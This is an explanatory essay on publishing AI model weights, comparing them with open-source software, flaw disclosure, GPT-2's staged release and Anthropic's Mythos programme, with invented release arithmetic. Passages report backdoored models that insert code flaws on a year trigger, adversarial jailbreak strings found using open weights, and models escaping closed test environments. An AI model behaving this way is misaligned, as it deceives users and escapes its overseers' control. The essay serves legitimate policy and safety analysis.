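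Nobel and colleagues argue that neither merging changes nor forking works with weights alone. If a bank and a hospital each fine-tune the same model, the developer can't just add both sets of changes to the original. (People do combine fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, but the results are hard to predict.) Whoever forks a model lacks the data to train a successor, which limits how far they can develop it.

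This is a strong objection to the idea that volunteers will improve Llama as they improved Linux. However, much of the software that people use to run, compress and fine-tune open models is itself open source, and improvements to it spread as they do with Linux. Nobel and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that Meta had a monopoly on the terms of Llama's successors. But by 2026 Meta had strong competition, and the best open models came from Chinese companies. These companies could afford to train their own models instead of building on Llama's weights.

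The claim about dependence is partly right. A customer with a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise its price or withdraw it, and can choose among several hosting companies. But the customer still needs someone to make the next model. Linux has many corporate contributors who would carry on if Intel stopped working on it, whereas if Z.ai stopped publishing weights, its users would keep GLM-5.3 while newer models overtook it. According to the R Street Institute, the Chinese government seems to be considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The institute concludes that the United States needs open models of its own, which is reasonable, but users would then depend on American developers to keep publishing.

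The economic case for sharing is still good. The Open Source Initiative cites a Harvard estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to the companies that use it, roughly what they would have to spend if each wrote its own. The same study estimated that writing all of it once would cost about $4 billion. Similarly, if ten companies each need a model that costs $100 million to train, sharing one saves them $900 million. But someone has to pay for a training run in advance, whereas thousands of people can each write a little of an operating system in their spare time. Bedor expects the money to come from chipmakers, start-ups and large companies that want cheap models. Their interests may change, and volunteers can't easily take over from a company that stops paying.

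### Finding and fixing a flaw

Programmers have a saying that many eyes make all bugs shallow. Anyone can read the code of an open-source program, find a faulty line and write a fix. The maintainers check the fix and release a new version, which many computers install automatically.

Outsiders can find faults in an open-weight model by trying it out, as they can with a hosted one. Having the weights also lets them look inside, but they can't read 744 billion numbers the way a programmer reads code, and there is usually no equivalent of a faulty line to correct. Repairing a model normally means training it further, which can leave part of the fault in place and unintentionally change other behaviour. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, add that some faults, such as bias, come from the training data and may be impossible to remove completely.

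Then the correction has to reach users. Seger and colleagues point out that many people fail to update ordinary software, even though outdated programs put their own computers at risk. A safety update to a model often removes an ability, so users who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version. Suppose that 95% of users install an update. An update that closes a hole in a web server would take away 95% of attackers' targets, but one that stops a model from writing exploits would achieve almost nothing, because the criminals would be among the 5% who kept the old version.

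"Secure" also has a narrower meaning in the Linux argument than the debate about open weights requires. It means that Linux is harder to break into because people inspect it. The main worry about GLM-5.3 is that criminals will use it to break into other systems, which requires no fault in the model. The argument has some force for faults that hurt a model's owner, such as one that lets an outsider trick a company's AI assistant into revealing customers' records, but very little for misuse. Zuckerberg addressed misuse separately in his 2024 letter, using an early form of his argument about armed defenders, and Linux provides no evidence for that argument.

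| Feature | An open-source program | Details of a software flaw | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall it, but updates reach most users | Nobody can recall them, but a fix makes them useless | Nobody can recall them |
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Scarce inputs | An ordinary computer is usually enough | The skill to exploit the flaw, which some models now supply | Computing power, which people can rent; for some harms, a laboratory too |
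| Available substitutes | Other programs, or a new one that volunteers write | Attackers may find the same flaw themselves | Hosted models and other open models |
| Offence–defence balance | Usually favours defence | Favours defence once people install the fix | Disputed, and different for each threat |
| Breadth of legitimate use | Very wide | Repairs and security research | Very wide |
| Visibility | Outsiders can often detect which version a server runs | Outsiders can often scan for unrepaired machines | Hard to see |

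### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Even for ordinary software, public inspection works less reliably than the saying about many eyes suggests. OpenSSL, which the R Street Institute lists among the successes of open source, encrypts connections to a large share of websites. At the end of 2011 its developers added a feature called the heartbeat, which lets two computers check that a connection still works. One sends a short message and its length, and the other sends the same message back. The code didn't check that the length was correct. An attacker could send a single letter, give its length as 64,000 letters, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords and secret keys.

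A German graduate student had written the code as an unpaid volunteer, and a British consultant on the OpenSSL team had approved it without seeing the mistake. Schneier writes in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used the software for free, but nobody took the time to review the code after its release. The flaw was in public view for more than two years. In the spring of 2014, Neel Mehta of Google found it by reading the code. Testers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently by sending unusual messages to a server, a method that also works on closed software.

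OpenSSL released a corrected version on 7 April, six days after Mehta's report. More than 309,000 public web servers were still vulnerable on 21 June, and a survey in January 2017 found nearly 180,000 devices that had never received the fix. The episode also made companies realise that OpenSSL, which they all relied on, had been getting only about $2,000 a year in donations. A group of large technology firms then began to fund it properly.

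Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending useful improvements to xz, a program that compresses files, while other accounts, probably also false, pressed its tired volunteer maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan eventually gained the power to publish new versions. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let its maker take over many Linux servers. Anyone could read xz's code, but the attacker hid most of the backdoor in files that looked like test data and put a crucial part only in the packaged releases, not in the public code.

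Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and announced it on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad version came out. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux systems, and their developers removed it by going back to an older version of xz.

Freund could identify the cause within days because he had the code to examine, though he did not find the backdoor by reading it. The attacker had also relied on the project's openness, since it accepted work from a stranger. So the record supports a modest version of Zuckerberg's claim, that open code makes a problem easier to understand once someone has noticed it, but doesn't ensure that anyone will look.

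Someone who hid a backdoor in a model would leave less to examine than someone who hid one in source code. In an experiment Anthropic published in January 2024, researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. An outsider with the weights could test such a model as often as they liked, but might never try the year that triggers the flaws.

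### What researchers can do with weights

Open weights are very useful to researchers even though they are hard to read. A researcher can watch what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, retrain it in ways the developer would not have thought of, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose weights the researchers did not have. Seger and colleagues cite this as a danger of open models, because attackers can use one to find ways round the safeguards of others. But the three companies also learned from the research about a weakness that affected all of them, and an attacker who discovered it first would not have published it.

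Some research needs more than a model's weights. Olmo, a model from the American institute Ai2, comes with its full training data and copies saved at different stages of training. Researchers added new information to the data and observed when the model memorised it and when it forgot it. The Open Source Initiative notes that this was possible only because Olmo is open source in the full sense. Studies like this help explain how models learn in general, and they don't require the most powerful model available.

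Seger and colleagues think outside scrutiny is more useful for finding complicated safety problems than for finding simple bugs, which is nearly the opposite of what the comparison with software suggests. They argue that developers could get much of the benefit with less risk by giving independently chosen auditors access to the weights, paying people who report dangerous behaviour, and releasing models in stages. These methods suit a company that wants a few dozen experts to test its latest model, but they are less suitable for students with unusual ideas that no committee would approve, who would lose the most if developers stopped publishing weights.

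### How programmers disclose a flaw

People who find a flaw in someone else's software face a small release decision of their own. Publishing the details at once lets attackers use them before a fix exists, but if the finders keep quiet, the maker may never fix the flaw. Most researchers tell the maker privately and publish later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual deadline as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes earlier.

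Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether this practice is a good model for AI. They proposed judging a publication by whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each group can use it, whether a good defence exists, and how easily that defence spreads. Publishing a software flaw does well on this test. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves, and the software's maker can usually write a complete fix within weeks and distribute it online.

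Security flaws outside software can be harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had exposed the weakness of the Clipper chip, showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Computer scientists were used to publishing such flaws, but locksmiths called it irresponsible to publish this one. It had no simple fix, because owners would have had to replace their locks and give up the convenience of a master key.

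Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI were more like the locks. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. That trick works because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can change. Automatic detectors of AI-made text and speech might help, but attackers can use a published detector to find out what gets past it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not weigh other benefits of publication, such as economic growth.

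Shevlane and Dafoe's main examples were fake news and impersonation, but by 2026 the best evidence of danger from open models concerned hacking. Hackers exploit flaws in software, which people can repair, so by their test the prospects for defence look better than they did for cloned voices. But unlike the details of a single flaw, a model that is good at hacking can keep finding new flaws, and defenders have to repair them all.

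Shevlane and Dafoe also found that a publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced it themselves. For weights, this includes anyone who can run a model but can't afford to train one, such as the ransomware gang that has to wait for an open model, and most hospitals and universities.

Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with advocates of marginal risk about whether a developer can justify a release by arguing that a rival will soon publish a similar model. They say developers should ignore this argument and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise everyone can use the same excuse, as with the five releases that each seem to add only $20 million of harm. The advice is sound for a group that can agree on a rule, but less helpful to a company whose competitors have made clear that they will publish anyway, since its restraint would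 then protect nobody.

### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI borrowed the idea of responsible disclosure in February 2019, when it announced a text generator called GPT-2. It published a small version but withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

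In August, before OpenAI had released the full model, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of it, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them, while OpenAI was waiting much longer. A team at the University of Washington had meanwhile built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The team first gave the largest version to researchers who asked by email, and made it public some months later.

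When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The outcome shows that this model was not very dangerous, and many people have concluded that the fears were silly, but OpenAI could not have been as confident of that in February. Between February and the full release, outside researchers tested how convincing readers found the model's text and whether extremists could adapt it, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output.

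A security researcher who finds a software flaw waits to publish it so that the maker can write a fix. OpenAI had no such reason to wait, because no fix could stop fake reviews from fooling readers. Its nine-month delay yielded information about the risk but did little to reduce it. The Brown students' copy is a poor precedent for 2026. Fifty thousand dollars was enough to match one of the best language models of 2019, but it would not come close to paying for a model like Mythos.

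### Mythos and the maintainers

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was closer to the way programmers handle a flaw, because defenders had something to fix. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and reports that more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more organisations in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

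The Linux Foundation pays Torvalds and supports much Linux development, yet it joined a programme that withheld a model's weights, and even ordinary access to the model, from the public. The foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* explains that maintainers might otherwise face a flood of newly discovered flaws. The foundation received $2.5 million of the donations for its security projects, so it had a financial reason to approve. Still, its support shows that an organisation can believe in open-source software without believing that every AI model should be open.

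Large companies with Mythos fixed their own software quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Open-source projects progressed much more slowly. The May figures below come from an Anthropic update and a copy of the company's online dashboard that Openwall (2026) preserved. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

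| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |

By November, Anthropic had reported fewer than one in seven of the flaws its models had found, and maintainers had fixed about one in eight of those reported. People have to confirm each flaw, write the report and design the repair. In its May update, Anthropic said that an average serious flaw took two weeks to fix and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In October, Anthropic was still short of people to check the findings, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). AI can now do the searching that the programmers' saying leaves to many eyes, but the number of volunteers who can make repairs has hardly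 changed.

The harshest assessment came from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes and doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings were real. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the numbers. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public register marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, so 629 is the better measure. The 94.2% is accurate but applies only to the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also includes real flaws that someone had already reported.

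VulnCheck also noted that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign of hype. This is weak evidence, because the programme was meant to repair flaws before attackers could use them.

VulnCheck is right about the burden on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that transfers data for a huge number of devices, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that, of the 34 he had analysed, 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. One project can't show how accurate the other reports were, but a volunteer has to spend time on the false ones too. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller search that checks every finding before reporting it, says that projects have fixed the flaws in 80%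 of its 120 reports.

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months later. Two weeks after that, Anthropic's register still listed only 202 flaws as fixed, though this count is probably too low. The head start helped companies that could repair their own products, but it ended before volunteers had dealt with most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

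Anthropic has continued to develop the Mythos line, apart from an interruption in June when the government's export order cut off Mythos 5. It released Mythos 5.2 in November, which it says is better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of a closed test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### Did the restriction keep anything back?

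The R Street Institute argues that Anthropic restricted access to a model but not to what the model can do. It says that within weeks of the announcement, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open models together. Aisle described this as using "a thousand adequate detectives" instead of one brilliant one. On this view, a restriction affects only who can use an ability easily, and everyone else finds another way to get it. The Brown students made a similar point about GPT-2.

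However, the two firms knew roughly where to look, because Anthropic had already announced which programs contained serious flaws. An attacker must also exploit a flaw after finding it. In Anthropic's later tests, Mythos Preview sometimes took full control of a program, but GLM-5.2 never did, even though it is newer than the models Vidoc and Aisle used. The criticism is therefore fairly strong for finding flaws but much weaker for exploiting them.

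If older open models could do everything Mythos did, publishing Mythos would have added little risk. Keeping it private would also have done defenders little harm, since they could have used the open models instead. The restriction matters only to the extent that Mythos was better than those models.

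## How can a decision use several analogies at once?

A company deciding whether to publish a model can use different analogies for different questions. The history of encryption may help it estimate how soon a rival will match the model, while the record of software patches shows how slowly people install fixes. The danger is that the company will apply the first analogy that comes to mind to every question, including those it fits badly. Scholars of government and of forecasting have each devised a method to prevent this.

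### Lists of likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt, the political scientist who had reviewed the swine flu programme, wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) with the historian Ernest May. They wanted officials facing a crisis to start by listing what they know, what is unclear and what they only presume. When someone brought up a past case, officials would also list how it resembled the present one and how it differed. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the purpose is to slow the "plunge toward action".

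For swine flu in 1976, the infections at Fort Dix were known, the virus's ability to spread outside the base was unclear, and many people presumed that it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. A list comparing 1976 with 1918 would have included, as a likeness, that the two viruses seemed related. One difference was that doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows influenza.

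*The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) recommends making such a list for each of several past cases and working out what each list implies. Lists for the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 would have supported making vaccine early, without suggesting deaths on the scale of 1918.

Neustadt and May also borrowed a question from Russell Alexander, a public-health professor. In March 1976 he had asked what evidence should make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Neustadt and May advised officials to decide in advance which new facts would change their minds. For an AI company, one such fact might be that its model took over a well-defended network in a test.

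A good decision can rest on bad reasoning about history. Neustadt and May supported President Truman's decision to send troops to South Korea in 1950 but criticised the false analogies he drew, according to The New York Review of Books. This makes their method hard to judge by its results. Their evidence consists of case histories whose outcomes they knew when they wrote them.

### Structured analogies

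Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, suspected that people look for one case that supports their forecast and then stop. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, their 2004 working paper, gives the example of American officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, relying on the Welsh port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled some 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

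Asking for more cases can greatly change a forecast. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum, which the team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He asked an experienced colleague how similar projects had gone. The colleague recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and the rest had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

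Green and Armstrong turned this into a procedure. An administrator writes a neutral description of the situation, lists the possible outcomes and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, lists how each case resembles and differs from the situation, and rates its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also picks the listed outcome that matches how each case ended. The administrator then takes the outcome of the top-rated case as that expert's forecast. Green and Armstrong gave this step to the administrator because they thought experts were better at supplying information than at combining it.

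Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that experts would not recognise them. In one, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Experts using their own judgement chose the right outcome 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and those who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time.

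The method was more accurate than unaided judgement on seven of the eight conflicts. It was right about the dam 92% of the time, compared with 50% for unaided judgement. It did worse on a nurses' pay dispute, at 57% compared with 73%. It was right about a hostile takeover only 8% of the time, while guessing at random would have been right 25% of the time.

The experiment is encouraging but limited. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and the forecasts were still wrong more often than right. The 60% figure may also reflect the experts' knowledge more than the method, since people with direct experience of a similar case probably know more about the subject.

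Later tests also show a benefit, but its size varies. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts about two government schemes, including a subsidy of up to €400 for students who bought laptops. The study used a simpler version of the method, in which the experts made the final forecasts themselves. This version reduced the average error by 8.4% compared with unaided judgement, but it did worse on two of the five questions. The experts recalled only about one similar case each. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, cite a much larger average reduction of 40%, across ten tests from three earlier studies.

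The best forecasts in the 2014 experiment came from five experts who met for dinner, pooled their cases and agreed on an answer. Their error was 54.4% lower than that of unaided judgement. The group's forecasts also beat its members' separate forecasts on four of the five questions, so the discussion seems to have helped. But this was a single group, and Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration made no difference.

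An AI company could use structured analogies for questions whose answers people can check later, such as whether a rival will publish an equally capable model within six months. Experts might list GPT-2, which two students copied in about six months, and Claude Mythos Preview, which GLM-5.3 roughly matched on one kind of hacking in four and a half months. The method doesn't help the company decide whether it ought to publish, because that also depends on how much people value the benefits and fear the harms.

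### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a company has a model that is good at hacking and knows that a rival will publish an equally good one in six months. If the company waits, criminals will cause 50 harmful incidents in that time. If it publishes the weights now, more people will attempt attacks, and 60 of these will succeed unless defenders use the model to stop them. These figures are invented.

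| Share of the 60 attempts that defenders stop | Incidents if the company publishes | Change from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 4 more |
| One in six | 50 | None |
| 20% | 48 | 2 fewer |

The break-even point is the share *d* at which the two choices lead to the same number of incidents:

60 × (1 − *d*) = 50, so *d* = 1/6, or about 17%

If publication raised the number of attempts to 75, defenders would have to stop a third of them. If the rival needed two years and rates stayed the same, there would be four times as many incidents on each side of the comparison, but the break-even share would still be one in six. A slower rival therefore makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which option is better, unless defenders improve with time.

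The company could also give selected defenders access to a hosted version. Attempts would then stay at 50, and if defenders stopped only 5% of them, 47.5 would remain. That is slightly fewer than if the company published the weights and defenders stopped 20%. The calculation leaves out every other benefit of open weights, but it shows that a release can reduce harm and still not be the safest choice.

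### Where the assumptions come from

A person who has only one analogy in mind may not notice that these figures are assumptions, because each seems obvious under one comparison and doubtful under another.

| Assumption | Seems obvious if you think of | Seems doubtful if you think of |
|---|---|---|
| A rival will match the model in six months | Encryption, which programmers abroad could write for themselves | The atomic bomb, which took the Soviet Union four more years |
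| Criminals will cause 50 incidents anyway | Guns, which outlaws already have | The 1918 virus, which was extinct until scientists rebuilt it |
| Publication adds only 10 attempts | A bomb design, which is useless without rare material | Fissile material, the part that most would-be bomb makers lack |
| Defenders will stop 20% of attempts | Open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair | A pathogen, which spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine |

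There is some evidence for the first assumption, since open models trailed hosted ones in hacking by four to seven months in July 2026. Nobody has good figures for the others. The record of Anthropic's search for software flaws is a poor guide to the last one, because it counts repaired flaws rather than prevented attacks. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them by November, but many flaws would never have attracted an attacker, and one repair can prevent hundreds of break-ins.

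Feeling certain is no substitute for such figures. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports on a study of experts' unaided forecasts of conflicts, in which the 68 most confident forecasts were right 28% of the time and the 35 least confident were right 41% of the time. With so few forecasts, the gap could be chance, but there was no sign that more confident forecasts were more accurate.

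### Why averages miss catastrophes

The calculation so far treats all incidents as equally bad. Suppose each costs $1 million and defenders will stop 20% of attempts, so publication saves $2 million. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that publication leads to an attack that shuts down hospitals across a country and costs $10 billion. The expected loss from that attack is $10 million, five times the saving, even though the release would look like a success 999 times out of 1,000.

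If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $1 million and publication would be worthwhile again. The break-even chance is 1 in 5,000, and we can't tell from past releases whether a new model's risk is above or below that. Even if every release carried the same risk, it would take about 15,000 releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 5,000.

Structured analogies don't solve this problem, because the case an expert rates as most similar will almost always have had an ordinary outcome. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and pathogens describe a typical release badly, but they are useful here because they make people consider the worst outcome. The company can then test the model for that outcome directly.

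### Who would have to wait?

In the invented case, everyone gets an equally good model on the same day. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* instead gives each group its own waiting time for a comparable model. The paper measures how much a release adds to a group's abilities, compared with withholding the model, with this formula:

added capability after *t* years = *q* × e^(−*λt*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which the group's members would find a substitute anyway, so they wait 1/*λ* years on average. The chance that a member still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*).

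In the paper's illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute for the model, and defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, so releasing a model equally useful to both would benefit defenders more. If these attackers instead waited five years and defenders eight months, the release would benefit attackers 3.7 times as much as defenders. Opportunistic criminals would hardly ever find a substitute themselves, so they gain almost the full value of the model in both cases.

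The model also estimates how often a head start for selected defenders would succeed, meaning that they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Whether a head start is long enough depends largely on how fast defenders work. With the baseline figures and defenders who need about five months on average, a six-month head start succeeds about 60% of the time. If defenders needed two years and attackers three months, even a year's head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

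The paper compares four policies on 2,048 combinations of assumptions, counting benefits as well as harm:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders the model first, then publish it | 31.3% |
| Keep access controlled | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the range of assumptions the analyst chose to try, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide. The useful result is that controlled access tends to be best when opportunistic misuse is severe and well-resourced attackers are slow to find substitutes, while publication with safeguards does well when many independent defenders produce real protection.

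The model has two limitations that matter for open weights. It assumes that groups find their substitutes independently, so it cannot represent a rival's release that supplies everyone at once, as GLM-5.3 did. It also takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input and leaves a fuller treatment of rare disasters to later work. In practice, it is mainly useful as a list of things to measure, such as how long small defenders wait and how often hosted models refuse their legitimate requests.

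### Tiers and alternatives

A government that can't estimate these quantities still needs a rule. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model to the extent that they have shown it to be safe. Most models would remain freely downloadable. Above certain risk thresholds, only approved researchers could download a model, much as they now get access to medical data from the UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with it in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

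This proposal changes who has to produce the evidence. In the invented case, a developer that couldn't show that defenders would stop at least one attempt in six would have to restrict the model, even if defenders would actually stop one in five. This precaution is reasonable when a mistake would be irreversible, but it can also restrict a model that would have helped.

Özcan and colleagues leave the hardest question, where to set the thresholds, to government safety institutes and other experts. They also acknowledge that one company can withhold a model while another publishes something similar. A tier that only some developers adopt may delay a new danger by only a few months. Models can also leak when downloads are limited to approved users, as Meta's first LLaMA model did.

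In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) worries more about what people do when they are refused access. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips. Elsewhere, open models are one of the few ways to run AI without sending data abroad. If governments restrict these models and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unsupervised copies.

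In the invented case, if withholding the model pushed users towards less careful suppliers and caused two extra incidents, there would be 52 incidents without the release instead of 50. Defenders would then have to stop only 8 of the 60 attempts, or about 13%, for publication to break even.

Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion raises the total risk. For example, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, but other would-be buyers may have given up. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey covered public AI tools of any kind, so it provides little evidence about restrictions on model weights.

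Gomes would keep weights widely available and put the controls in the chips that run them. The proposal uses several analogies, each for a specific purpose. It draws on aviation for ways to certify equipment and investigate failures, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency for how states might share oversight. The gradual phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer shows that new rules can work while old equipment is still in use. This is a careful use of analogy, because Gomes doesn't need AI to resemble an aeroplane or a reactor as a whole.

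The last of these analogies is the weakest. Each refrigerator that leaks old chemicals adds a little to the damage, so replacing most of them solves most of the problem. But a single attacker with an old, uncontrolled chip may be enough to cause a disaster. Many of the chip controls Gomes describes also don't exist yet.

### What does the arithmetic leave out?

A critic could object that dividing a decision into features and numbers hides value judgements. Counting incidents gives an attack on a hospital the same weight as an attack on a shoe shop. It also leaves out the dissident who needs a private model, and the danger of a few companies controlling an important technology. Stopping the count after six months also affects the answer.

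The features can also influence one another. If defenders have only enough staff to stop ten attacks, they will stop one in six when there are 60 attempts but one in eight when there are 80. An analyst who applied the first rate to 80 attempts would expect about 67 incidents instead of 70. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* finds a similar dependence, in that attackers' quick access to substitutes is a good argument for release only if defenders can turn their own access into working protection. A historian who knows a case well may notice such connections, which a table tends to hide by listing each feature separately.

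This objection is right about the risk, but relying on a single analogy increases that risk. Someone who says that weights are like plutonium is also judging their benefits, without saying so. A critic can find the figure of 20% in a written calculation and ask where it came from.

There is also some evidence that dividing a problem into parts improves estimates. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, report that it reduced error by 42% in 15 tests involving high uncertainty. They also cite a review of 30 studies in which combining several forecasts reduced error by an average of 12%. Both results concern questions with a correct answer. They support using several analogies to estimate how many attacks will succeed, but not to decide how many extra attacks to accept in order to protect a dissident's privacy. An analyst can report the effects on attacks and privacy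 separately instead of adding them into one total, so that the decision-makers have to weigh them.

Role-play may work better than a table for predicting how parties will interact. Green and colleagues describe a test in which people acted out the parties to eight conflicts. Their decisions matched the real outcome 62% of the time, compared with 31% for experts' unaided judgement. Before publishing a model, a company could ask people to play its rival, a criminal gang and a tired software maintainer. But the conflicts in the test had only a few parties, and no group of players can fully anticipate the plans of the thousands of strangers a released model reaches.
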